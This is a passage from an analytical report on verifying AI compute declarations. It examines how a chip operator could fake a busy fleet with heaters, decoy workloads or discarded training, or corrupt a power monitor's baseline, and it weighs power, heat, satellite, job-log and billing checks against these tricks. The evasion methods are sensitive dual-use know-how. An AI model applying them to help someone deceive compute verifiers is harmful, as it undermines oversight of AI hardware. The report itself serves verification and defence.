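An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the threshold, and the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run altogether. It still flagged undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a test with undisguised training wouldn't have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared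 work.

### From hiding work to faking it

The operators in these studies try to hide training, whereas a decoy fleet's operator tries to fake it. If a detector mistakes a heater for a training run, a verifier looking for hidden training gets a false alarm, but a verifier looking for decoys wrongly passes the operator.

Kimpson and colleagues explicitly assume that their operator doesn't run a "semantic decoy", a load that reproduces the physical schedule of training without training a model. They argue that faking the activity it wants to conceal "buys a concealing operator nothing". That is sensible for their problem, but an operator with a decoy fleet wants to fake training, so it would run exactly this kind of load.

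They do report what happens when such loads occur for other reasons. In an appendix, they simulated five loads that don't train a model and gave them to three classifiers, all of which separated training from inference perfectly:

- a job that performs a complete training iteration and then discards the update
- a job that computes the changes to the model but never applies them
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle
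- a power controller that steps up and down 0.4 times a second
- inference whose load rises and falls on a regular beat, 0.9 times a second

Every classifier labeled all five as training in at least 97% of the traces. The results for the discarded update and the non-AI program are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulation represented the update as ordinary training and the program as training with smoother transitions. The classifiers were therefore likely to label both as training. The results for the controller and the rhythmic inference are more informative, because the researchers didn't build them from the training model.

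Behind the simulation is an argument that applies to any meter. The verifier's decision can depend only on the readings. If a decoy and real work produce readings with the same statistical distribution, then

Pr(pass | decoy) = Pr(pass | real work)

If decoys produce the same pattern of power readings as real AI work, a threshold strict enough to fail 90% of them would also fail 90% of honest operators. A better classifier can't change this, and a better meter would help only if it detected a physical difference that the old one missed.

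The chip-level studies suggest that such differences exist for crude loads. Kimpson's non-AI loads included matrix multiplication, programs limited by memory speed, and decoy programs made to run in cycles. None of these appeared in the recordings of declared work. During almost an hour of non-AI load on the test day, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A conventional classifier that looked for training correctly raised no alarm, since there was no training to find. The signature check is therefore more useful than the classifier against decoys, because it raises an alarm at anything that isn't the declared work.

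Detecting the periodic decoys was a narrower success than it sounds. The declared work was inference and idling, so the monitor only had to detect that the cycles didn't resemble those. If the operator had declared training, the verifier would have needed to separate an imitation of training from real training, which Kimpson didn't test. His scores for non-AI work and for training fell in the same range, from 0.66 to 0.71, but they measure how far each load is from inference and idling, so two loads with the same score can still differ from each other.

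Idle chips passed Kimpson's check because he treated idling as declared work. A verifier looking for decoys could leave idling out of the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson used recordings of decode alone, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He counted this as a failure, but a verifier could use it to detect idle chips. The invented operator declares 70% occupancy, so probes on a random sample of its chips should show them idle about 30% of the time. That would give the verifier an independent occupancy figure, which a reading of total power doesn't provide.

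The operator of a decoy fleet could also corrupt the recording by running synthetic load while the verifier records what it believes to be customers' work. The synthetic load would then become the standard and pass every day, while real customers' jobs might set off the alarm.

### Honest sites also run synthetic load

Large training jobs cause power swings that can damage grids, and operators have started to remove them. A verifier therefore can't rely on synthetic load alone as grounds for suspicion, or on the absence of swings as proof that no training took place.

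One way to smooth out training's power pulses is to fill the gaps between them with pointless arithmetic. Ardestani and colleagues ran a small dummy program alongside training at Meta's site. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. It removed the pulses completely and slowed the real work by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues built a similar program, called Firefly, that multiplies matrices whenever a chip's activity falls. They also describe a setting on Nvidia's GB200 chips that holds power above a chosen floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy.

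Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a "power burner" mode that keeps a chip drawing power after its work stops, then gradually reduces the draw. An operator might be able to misuse this mode to keep idle chips warm, but it is meant for short periods, and the operator could easily run matrix multiplications instead.

The same racks store energy in capacitors, which charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. Nvidia reports that these largely removed the fluctuations in one training test. Slow, large swings might still be partly visible. For example, a chip that draws 1,000 watts for 0.65 seconds and then 100 watts for 0.35 seconds averages 685 watts. Flattening that cycle takes 0.65 × (1,000 − 685), or about 205 joules of storage, but Nvidia fits only 65 joules per chip. More storage could remove the swings altogether.

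Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the energy store and the chips, where the power rhythm is still intact. That wouldn't help if the operator smooths the load with dummy arithmetic, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. An operator that declares training but shows a flat load may therefore be smoothing it at its electricity company's request. The verifier could ask the operator to switch the smoothing off for a few minutes, on a group of chips small enough not to disturb the grid.

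### Which decoys should stand out

In the first two rows of the table, "flat" would contradict a declaration of training without smoothing, but not necessarily a declaration of inference.

| Load | At the site's meter | With a probe at the chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | Flat | Chip is idle or absent | Inference |
| Endless matrix multiplication | Flat | Probably stands out | Measured on single chips |
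| Program that pulses about once a second | Looks like training | Differs from inference; unknown against training | Simulated for the meter, measured on one chip |
| Real training, result discarded | Looks like training | Probably looks like training | Simulated for the meter, partly measured on one chip |
| Real inference on invented prompts | Looks like inference | Probably looks like inference | Inference |

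The last two rows matter most because the physical work is the same whether or not anyone uses the result. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates, just as it flagged ordinary training. This is consistent with the two being indistinguishable but doesn't prove it, since he compared each with inference and never with the other. Still, there is no obvious source of a difference.

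Careless operators might still be caught. Real training jobs start, stop, save their progress and sometimes crash, so a program that pulsed without interruption for six weeks would look odd. When Vercellino and colleagues adapted a language model on H100s, the chips spent about three minutes loading before the regular pattern began. An operator faking inference might send invented prompts on a fixed schedule, which creates a regular pattern that ordinary demand lacks. The operator can avoid this by copying the timing of real requests. Vercellino and colleagues mention a public Microsoft dataset of more than 44 million requests, collected over nine days. A verifier could check for copies of public datasets, but small changes to the timing would probably defeat that check.

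An operator whose chips are gone has a harder problem because it can't run real work on them, but the rhythm of the power at the site's meter doesn't show how many chips are running. Suppose the invented operator declares one training job on 7,000 chips, each of which alternates between 600 and 80 watts. The computing load should then swing by 7,000 × 520 W, or 3.64 MW. If the job runs on only the 6,000 remaining chips, the swing is 3.12 MW, and heaters can make up the missing average power. The verifier would need to know the job very well to notice that the swing is 14% too small, since published figures for the depth of the dips range from 30% to 80%. The operator could also switch some of the heaters on and off in time with the chips.

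Probes at the chips would work better, because the verifier could choose serial numbers from the registry and ask to see the current drawn by those chips. The operator would then need a device at the end of each cable that draws current like a working H100. It is an open question whether an older or cheaper processor could do that.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

None of the three studies tested whether its detector could tell real work from a deliberate imitation. A useful test would need a cluster of at least a few dozen servers, so that the chips have to wait for each other. It would also need trusted meters at the electrical panels and probes on some of the chips. One team would run ordinary training and serve real users. A second team would try to imitate that work with heaters, matrix multiplications, pulsed programs, older chips, discarded training and invented prompts.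 The verifiers would see only the declarations and the readings, and would judge each session real or fake.

The second team should know how the detector works and should include some kinds of decoy that the verifiers haven't seen. Half the sessions should use power smoothing. The main results would be the share of decoys that pass, the share of honest sessions that fail, and each decoy's running cost per chip imitated.

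I expect the verifiers to catch constant loads easily with the probes, but to do no better than guessing when the operator runs real training and discards the results. How well they would do on pulsed programs and older chips is much harder to predict, and those cases matter most for a fleet with missing hardware. A probe adds little evidence beyond a serial number if cheap equipment can reproduce the current of a working H100. Otherwise, the operator has to keep a real accelerator behind every probe the verifier might check.

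## Heat and cooling as a second measurement

Any device turns the electricity it draws into heat, whether it is a working H100, an old processor or a heater. At 70% occupancy, the invented fleet's equipment draws 7.44 MW, so the cooling system has to remove about 7.44 MW of heat. A verifier can therefore measure the same quantity twice, with an electricity meter on the power cable and a heat meter on the cooling pipe.

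### The heat balance

In many newer AI data centers, water or a similar coolant flows past the chips. The heat it carries away is

Q = ṁ·c·ΔT

Q is the heat removed each second, ṁ is the mass of water that passes each second, c is the energy that warms a kilogram of water by 1 °C (about 4,186 joules), and ΔT is the difference between the water's temperature on the way out and on the way in. If the water warms by 10 °C, the invented site needs a flow of

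ṁ = 7,440,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 178 kg per second

or about 178 liters per second. With 4,000 chips gone and the other 6,000 always busy, the equipment gives off only 5.4 MW. The same 178 liters would then warm by 7.3 °C, or the operator could slow the pumps to 129 liters per second and keep the 10 °C rise.

The verifier needs both the coolant's flow rate and its temperatures, because sites use widely different combinations of the two. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) covers simulated racks that warm their coolant by 10 to 41 °C. With a 41 °C rise, a flow of 43 liters per second would carry away the whole 7.44 MW.

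The instruments are a flow meter and two thermometers, one on the supply pipe and one on the return. *iDataCool* (2013), which describes a water-cooled computer of three racks, reports accuracies of 1% for an ultrasonic flow meter, about 10% for simpler flow meters, and 0.2 °C for thermometers in contact with the water. If each thermometer is off by 0.2 °C, the measurement of a 10 °C rise could be off by 4%. The heat figure would then be wrong by at most about 5% with the ultrasonic meter and about 14% with a simpler one. Either meter is accurate enough to distinguish 5.4 MW from 7.44 MW, which is a 27% shortfall.

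A larger uncertainty is how much of the heat reaches the water. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) compared the heat removed by water with the electricity used on a cluster where water cooled everything, including the power supplies and network switches. The water carried off about 90% of the electrical power. That share didn't fall when the incoming water was warmer, which suggests little heat was leaking into the room, so some of the missing 10% may be measurement error. A verifier would do better to measure the normal ratio at each site than to assume 100%.

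Other sites cool only the hottest parts with liquid and the rest with air. An operator whose water carries away 5.4 MW of heat could claim that air removes the other 2.04 MW. That would take about 170 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C. Fans that move this much air are hard to hide, and an inspector can measure the airflow.

The operator normally owns these sensors and could use the formula to invent plausible readings, so the verifier should install its own or inspect and seal the existing ones. Some ultrasonic flow meters clamp onto the outside of a pipe, so the verifier can install one without interrupting the cooling.

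### What heat adds to an electricity reading

A heat meter is most useful when the verifier doubts the electricity figures. Suppose the operator's rack meters report 7.44 MW, but the verifier measures only 5.4 MW of heat in the water and almost none in the air. Servers can't store the difference, so the rack meters are wrong or someone has altered them.

A heat meter also registers heat from chips powered by an on-site generator, whose electricity bypasses the grid meter. A heater outside the hall raises the grid meter's reading but doesn't warm the hall's coolant. Putting a heat meter on each hall's coolant loop therefore narrows down where the electricity is going.

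Heat readings contradict a declaration most clearly when the operator reports a busy site but the site gives off little heat. Unplugged replicas give off none, and 10,000 genuine chips give off only 3.8 MW when idle, about half of what the declaration implies. But a reading of 5.4 MW is as ambiguous as the matching electricity reading, because it could also come from an intact fleet at 31% occupancy.

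The temperature of the cooling water changes too slowly to show the pulses in power use during training, which come about a second apart. If the cooling loop holds 100 tonnes of water, 7.44 MW takes almost a minute to warm it by 1 °C, so the pulses average out.

### Water use

Some sites get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.4 million joules, so if all 7.44 MW of heat left this way, the hypothetical site would lose about 3.1 liters of water per second, or 270 cubic meters a day. At 5.4 MW, it would lose about 195 cubic meters a day. The water company, which has no stake in the chips, can provide this figure from its meter.

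The estimate is rough because towers also drain water to keep minerals from building up, and in cold weather more of the heat leaves by warming the air. An operator could also inflate its water use by running water down the drain. A site with cooling towers that buys almost no water is worth questioning, but buying a quarter less than expected could have many causes. Sites that cool a closed loop with dry air use very little water even when they are busy, so their water bills don't help show whether the chips are working.

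### Counting cooling units from above

A verifier without access to the site can still count the cooling equipment outside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group does this for its database of AI data centers. Analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite images with pixels of 30 cm or less, then count the units and their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts fan number, fan size and floor area into cooling capacity. The computing equipment's power follows from

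IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 MW for a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. That almost exactly matched what a permit implied. Estimates for other sites fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as a figure based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those reference values, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications suggest that an error could reach a factor of two.

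Mistaking the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of chips.

Even so, a count can refute a large exaggeration. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data center in Memphis, had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 MW of cooling. If the true figure were twice that, the site would still have only 700 MW of cooling. The announcement seems to have been premature rather than baseless, since *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) puts the site's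 computing load at nearly 1 GW by July 2026.

Counting cooling units is much less useful against the invented operator. Its 10,000 chips give off 9 MW at full load, so an estimate within a factor of 1.4 could be from 6.4 to 12.6 MW. That overlaps the range for 6,000 chips, which is 3.9 to 7.6 MW. Even a perfect count wouldn't help if the operator built the site for 10,000 chips and later shipped 4,000 of them away, because the cooling units would still be there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, so it indicates capacity rather than use.

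Ordinary photographs are better for testing whether a site could have been running on a given date. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image taken less than three weeks earlier, and that the steel seemed to be only nearing completion in August. Photographs like these would make it easy to disprove an operator's claim that chips were working in such a building.

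Finding the missing chips at their new site is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. This conclusion rests on a single test, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 4.5 MW site for the 4,000 missing chips would probably use air-cooled chillers. The paper notes that these are also common on hospitals and hotels.

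### Thermal images

Thermal infrared cameras measure surface temperature, so they can provide evidence that a data center is running as well as evidence of its capacity. Resolution is the main obstacle. The American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have thermal pixels 100 meters across, and together they pass over a place every eight days, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a building for 10,000 H100s at roughly 2,000 square meters, a fifth of one Landsat pixel, so its heat would blend with that of the surrounding roofs and roads.

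SatVu, which sells thermal images, launched a sharper satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. At its best resolution of 3.5 meters, the same building would cover about 160 pixels. The European Space Agency expects SatVu's full constellation to image any building several times a day, but HotSat-2 is only the second of seven planned satellites.

| Method | Finest detail | How often | Use for the invented site |
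|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photograph | 30 cm or less | To order, if the sky is clear | Rough cooling capacity |
| Landsat thermal image | 100 m | Every 8 days | Very little |
| HotSat-2 thermal image | 3.5 m | Several times a day only with the full constellation | Which cooling units are warm |
| Exhaust gas, from NASA's TEMPO instrument | 2 × 4.5 km | Hourly, over the contiguous United States | None |

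The exhaust method detects nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* used it to measure emissions from the plant that powers Colossus 2, a site about a hundred times as large as the invented one.

SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports the company's claim that the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu says it can also detect when only one part of a campus draws power, even though the owner calls the campus operational. These are a vendor's claims, but the physics is sound, and such an image could contradict an operator's claim to be running ten halls when it is running only one.

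Finding the invented site's 27% shortfall from orbit would be much harder. A satellite measures surface temperature, but most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Twice as many fans can remove the same heat at a lower temperature, so an analyst would need to know the airflow to convert the image into megawatts. Clouds block the view, and wind and sunshine change roof temperatures. The World Meteorological Organization's satellite listing, *HOTSAT-2*, gives the daytime pass as noon, when the sun heats roofs strongly. Night images avoid that problem, and SatVu's sensor can take them.

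Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. A steady temperature may help to find a data center, but it doesn't show that the chips are busy, since idle servers and heaters also give off steady heat. A site that serves real users may warm and cool with demand.

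Some cooling designs hide a site's heat from thermal cameras. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that thermal detection of a submerged site is unlikely to work except in very shallow or calm water. A building on land that passes its heat to a river or a district heating network could also look cool from above, even when its chips are running as declared. A verifier who finds a cold roof should learn how the site is cooled before accusing anyone. A heat meter on the pipes would show whether the site is producing heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones to work out when a data center has started operating, but a state that is hiding something can refuse permission for the flights.

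### Load banks: heat without computing

The Rockdale site in SatVu's image mines bitcoin. Its warm chillers and transformers are good evidence that the machines were running, but the chillers and transformers would look much the same if the machines were training a language model. The heat could also come from something other than computers.

Before servers go into a new data center hall, contractors routinely connect electric heaters called load banks in their place and run them at the planned load to check that the power supply and cooling can cope. During the test, the meters register megawatts, the water warms as expected and the chillers run under heavy load, even though the building may not contain a single accelerator. A thermal image that seems to show the day a site went into service may instead show this test.

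Heaters in the cooled hall raise the electricity and heat readings together, so a second trusted meter confirms only that the load is real. The invented operator would need 2.04 MW of heaters to close its gap. Running them would cost about $2.2 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the power for cooling, while the missing chips are worth at least $140 million.

An inspector inside the building is more likely to detect load banks than any thermometer is, because these heaters don't look much like server racks. Finding one doesn't prove deception, since sites also use load banks to test their backup generators. But these tests are occasional and leave maintenance records. Load banks that run day and night in a hall full of supposedly rented accelerators would be much harder to explain.

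## Checking that the reported workloads ran, and ran at the site

A heater can draw the declared power and warm the cooling water, but it can't train a model or answer a prompt. An operator that claims its accelerators are busy should therefore be able to show their output. By checking that output, a verifier can expose a hall of heaters even if every meter reading matches the operator's declarations.

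### Adding up the job log

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job with its chip count, hours and result. The verifier checks that the entries are true and adds up the chip-hours. Under a treaty, the aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain for a secret training run. To find a decoy fleet, the verifier would instead check whether the operator has logged more work than its chips could do.

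At 70% occupancy, the invented fleet's log should contain 168,000 chip-hours a day. The 6,000 remaining chips can supply at most 144,000, so at least 24,000 of the logged chip-hours, or one in seven, could not have run at the site. As with the power readings, declaring a lower occupancy removes the contradiction. At 60% or less, 6,000 chips can do all the declared work, so every entry can be true.

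Converting results into chip-hours is also difficult. Baker and colleagues use this formula:

chip-hours = operations in the job / (chip's top speed per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of the chip's top speed that the job achieves. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, and training commonly reaches around 50%. Suppose the 6,000 chips run constantly at 50%. If the operator reports 43% instead, the same results account for 168,000 chip-hours a day and the gap disappears.

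If an operator ran real jobs but overstated the hours they took, the claim would be hard to disprove. The verifier could time the jobs on the same type of chip, but work spread over thousands of chips tends to run less efficiently than on a small test cluster. The verifier could also credit only the hours an efficient operator would need, but then an honest operator with inefficient software would fail the check too. Compute accounting is therefore much better at catching invented jobs than padded hours.

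### Re-running a sample

Shavit (2023) proposed verifying rules on AI training by keeping detailed records and repeating parts of the work. Later proposals extend this to inference and other computing. A check could go as follows:

1. The operator sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of each log entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry.
2. The verifier picks entries at random.
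3. The operator supplies what it takes to repeat them, such as the model, the input data, the software settings and the seeds of any random numbers.
4. A trusted cluster repeats part of each job. For training, it starts from one checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model) and tests whether it arrives at the next. For inference, it runs some of the same prompts.
5. The cluster compares the results and releases only a pass or a fail.

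In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier provides and guards the cluster's chips so that it can trust the results. The operator controls what information leaves the building to protect its secrets.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, k random checks miss every false entry with probability (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.1 and k = 30, this is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

| Share of the log that is false | Checks | Chance of missing every false entry |
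|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 30 | 1% |
| 10% | 30 | 4% |
| 1% | 30 | 74% |
| 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 4% |

How the verifier draws the sample matters, but the size of the log doesn't, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Suppose the day's log has 1,000 entries, and a single invented job accounts for all 24,000 false chip-hours. If the verifier picks 30 entries at random, it will miss that job 97% of the time. Picking 30 chip-hours at random instead, and checking the jobs they belong to, reduces the chance of missing it to about 1%.

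The formula also assumes that every false entry fails its check. If half of them pass, the 4% rises to 21%. Honest entries can fail as well. If 1% fail because of muddled records, about a quarter of honest operators will fail at least one of 30 checks, so a single failure should lead to more checks before any accusation.

### Why correct results can differ

Correct computations don't always meet the simplest standard, an exact match. Chips round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of prompts it is processing together. *Hawkeye* (2026) therefore warns that simply comparing outputs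 isn't enough to verify a computation.

One solution is to allow small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each operation in the model. The limits have to be smaller than the difference cheating would make. For example, an operator short of chips might run a small model and log the hours of a large one, and loose limits could let the small model's answers pass.

Another solution is to record enough detail for an exact match. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated language-model inference on Nvidia chips and got outputs identical to the last bit. The repeat run had to use the same type of chip, model weights, software versions, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one extra number per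 step. Outputs did not match exactly for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In one test, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier might therefore be able to check inference without any of the operator's chips.

Training is harder to reproduce exactly than inference because more of its software adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, though deterministic replacements exist. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical comparison will remain necessary for inference too, wherever operators mix chip types and custom software. That seems right for a verifier dealing with many companies, but a verifier that can require a single operator to log its settings could insist on exact matches for most inference.

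### Passing the check without doing the work

A result that reproduces correctly may still have come from a shortcut. Baker and colleagues describe an operator that joins pieces of different training runs into one record. Each piece reproduces correctly, and a random sample will probably miss the joins. An operator could also write "training" code that copies finished model weights from a data file. Possible defenses include requiring a verifiably random starting point and data order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it saw last. Researchers have tested these defenses in only a few experiments.

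A decoy fleet's operator has more use for tricks that inflate the amount of work. The operator could log one job several times with slight changes, submit code full of calculations that never ran, or choose prompts whose answers can be predicted by a method that takes less computation. Suggested countermeasures are to search the log for near-duplicates, inspect the code, and compare the model's intermediate values as well as its final answers. Baker and colleagues consider the second trick the hardest to detect.

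Two alternatives to re-running also have problems. Detailed performance counters inside a chip could show what each program does, but Rahman and Tajdari report that a monitoring system based on them adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so these counters are suitable only for brief spot checks. A verifier could instead check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, without seeing the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that producing such proofs for the largest models is still orders of magnitude too slow and costly. Kimpson and colleagues also cite 2026 research showing that some cryptographic proofs of inference can pass verification even when the claimed work was not done.

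### Tying the work to the site

Even a perfect match shows only that some chips somewhere did the work. Cankaya found that A100s rented from two different companies gave identical outputs. Rounding can reveal the wrong type of chip, so older processors used in place of H100s would probably fail the check. But the invented fleet's 4,000 missing chips are the same type as the registered ones. If the operator runs them abroad, it can log their jobs as the site's own, and every re-run will match.

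**Network monitoring.** Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between servers or racks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device at the site's boundary that hashes the content of all traffic in and out and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data for checking.

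Both proposals are designed to catch hidden work, so their usefulness against decoys is an inference. If the jobs ran abroad, the site would have to forward the prompts and receive the answers, and the operator would need to explain that traffic when the verifier challenged it.

The boundary device is designed mainly to keep secrets from leaving the site, and it doesn't limit what someone could hide in incoming traffic. A sham customer could send a "prompt" that contains answers computed elsewhere. The design also depends on there being no other connection, so one hidden fiber would defeat it. It still needs testing in hardware.

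Network taps inside the site would provide better evidence of training, because the chips exchange large amounts of data in every iteration. An operator who ran the training elsewhere would have to fill the hall's network with convincing traffic. However, the most thorough taps would require newly designed hardware close to the chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest making a job depend on a value that the verifier supplies, much like the random number in a location check, to stop operators from inventing records afterwards. Even with a short deadline, this is much weaker evidence of where the job ran. A signal in optical fiber needs about 10 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 km away and return, while an answer of 600 tokens (words or parts of words), at roughly 30 milliseconds each, takes 18 seconds. The delay from sending the job to another site would be too small to distinguish from normal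 variation. Timed tests of whether a full accelerator is answering might complement this method.

A deadline is more useful for measuring capacity, because work that keeps 10,000 chips busy for an hour would take 6,000 chips an hour and 40 minutes. But an operator that can still use the missing chips abroad would finish on time.

The short-notice test for idle chips is stronger if the verifier also watches its own power meter. Baker and colleagues combine re-execution with meters to look for hidden computation. Using both to detect decoys is an inference from their approach.

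Suppose the verifier sends different work to each of the 3,000 chips that the operator reports as idle, without saying in advance when the job will start or how long it will last. The load at the site's electrical panels should rise by 3,000 × 520 W, or 1.56 MW, when the job starts and fall by the same amount when it ends. The chips should also return correct results.

With only 6,000 chips, the operator could pass by taking 3,000 of them away from customers and switching on 1.56 MW of heaters, though the customers would probably notice. A full-load test of all 10,000 chips prevents this if the work must have checkable results, because 6,000 chips can finish only 60% of it in time, however many heaters are running.

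The missing chips could do the other 40% if the operator still controls them. Chips it has sold can't help unless the new owner is willing to stop its own work at short notice. The test is therefore strong against a smuggler who has sold the hardware but weak against a company that has moved it to a secret site of its own. In the second case, the results and the meter readings could agree even though the electricity went into heaters. The verifier would have to search the halls, or use probes at the chips to check for the power pattern of real work.

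### Whether anyone wanted the results

Even if every entry is true and every job ran at the site, the operator may have run the jobs only for show. Re-running a job confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether anyone had a use for the result. This problem mainly arises with complete fleets, such as chips that an intermediary is holding for onward shipment.

Records of the data add a little evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could trace a sample of its data to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it, which would help catch data doctored to defeat other checks. A traceable origin isn't much evidence of a real purpose, because decoy operators and honest developers can both train on public data. Repetition is more suspicious, and the search for near-duplicates should find an operator that trains the same model on the same text every week.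 But an operator that changes a few settings each time would look much like a researcher comparing settings.

A real project usually leaves traces outside the job log, such as a budget, messages about failed runs, or a later job that uses the finished model. The verifier could pick a job and ask who requested it and what happened to the result. It could also ask the staff. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately compare the operator's declarations with what they know of their own work, and note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Inventing a few documents is easier than getting that many people to support a false account of their work. At a rental company, though, the staff may not know what customers do with the chips.

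Customers' own records are useful for checking that reported workloads ran at the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a cloud provider compiles its allocation logs, billing and usage records for each customer and calculates how much computing each one received. It also proposes that providers share information, since a customer could evade a limit by splitting work among several of them. This sharing might also expose a decoy fleet's operator who rents computing from another provider and logs the results as the fleet's own.

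Large customers could also keep their own copies of their prompts and give them to the verifier on request. Baker and colleagues suggest this to protect privacy, but it would also give the verifier a record that the operator didn't write. A sham customer can keep false records, so the verifier would want to compare them with invoices and payments.

None of these records can prove that a job was pointless. Developers often abandon experiments, so an unused result is a reason to ask questions only if it is part of a pattern.

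### Confidentiality and cost

Job records can contain an AI company's model weights, code and training data, as well as its customers' private prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls needing access to code a major downside of re-running. It argues that this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons if governments come to treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. A trusted cluster would reduce the exposure, but both sides have to believe that it doesn't leak. The paper estimates that partial re-running needs one to five years of development.

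Keeping prompts for later checks also conflicts with the promise some AI companies make to certain customers not to store them. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days, or having the verifier choose a small sample from the hashes so that the operator stores only that sample. They also consider exempting small customers from checks. An operator could exploit that exemption by spreading 24,000 invented chip-hours a day over thousands of small accounts, so identity checks on a sample of those customers, which the proposal includes, would be essential.

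The amount of computing needed for a re-run depends on the type of work. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 typical language-model answers would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least ten times as many if they have to imitate a GPU's rounding. Training takes much more computing. If each sampled job uses 1,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, re-running 30 of the intervals between checkpoints takes 30,000 chip-hours. That is only 0.6% of the work declared for the invented fleet in a month, but it would occupy a trusted cluster of 100 chips for twelve and a half days. With checkpoints every six minutes, re-running 30 intervals would occupy the cluster for 30 hours, though the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

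A verifier that can't get access to the operator's records can still send its own work, which exposes none of the operator's secrets. A ten-minute test of the whole invented fleet would take about 1,170 chip-hours from customers, or 0.7% of a day's declared work, plus the time to pause and restart their jobs. The test would show only what the operator could run that day, so the verifier would still need the log to check the weeks before.

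## Matching billed hours and revenue to the hardware

If a company rents out accelerators, its invoices also record their work. Unlike a job log, an invoice involves an outside customer who has to pay it, so the verifier can ask that customer whether the sale took place. The verifier can also compare total sales with what the registered chips could have supplied.

### The impossible-hours test

A rental company's revenue over a period is

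revenue = chips × hours in the period × occupancy × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. Leaving out the price gives the number of GPU-hours sold, which is easier to check. A year has 8,760 hours, so the invented operator's declaration implies sales of

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.70 = 61.3 million GPU-hours

The 6,000 chips still on the site can supply at most

6,000 × 8,760 = 52.6 million GPU-hours

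So at least 8.8 million of the declared hours can't have come from the site. The job log contains the same contradiction, but the operator can blame inefficient software for inflated hours in the log. A customer who pays by the hour is likely to object if the bill includes inflated hours.

The verifier has to count whole chips. An operator can divide an H100 into as many as seven parts and rent them to different customers, so one chip could legitimately produce seven billed hours in an hour.

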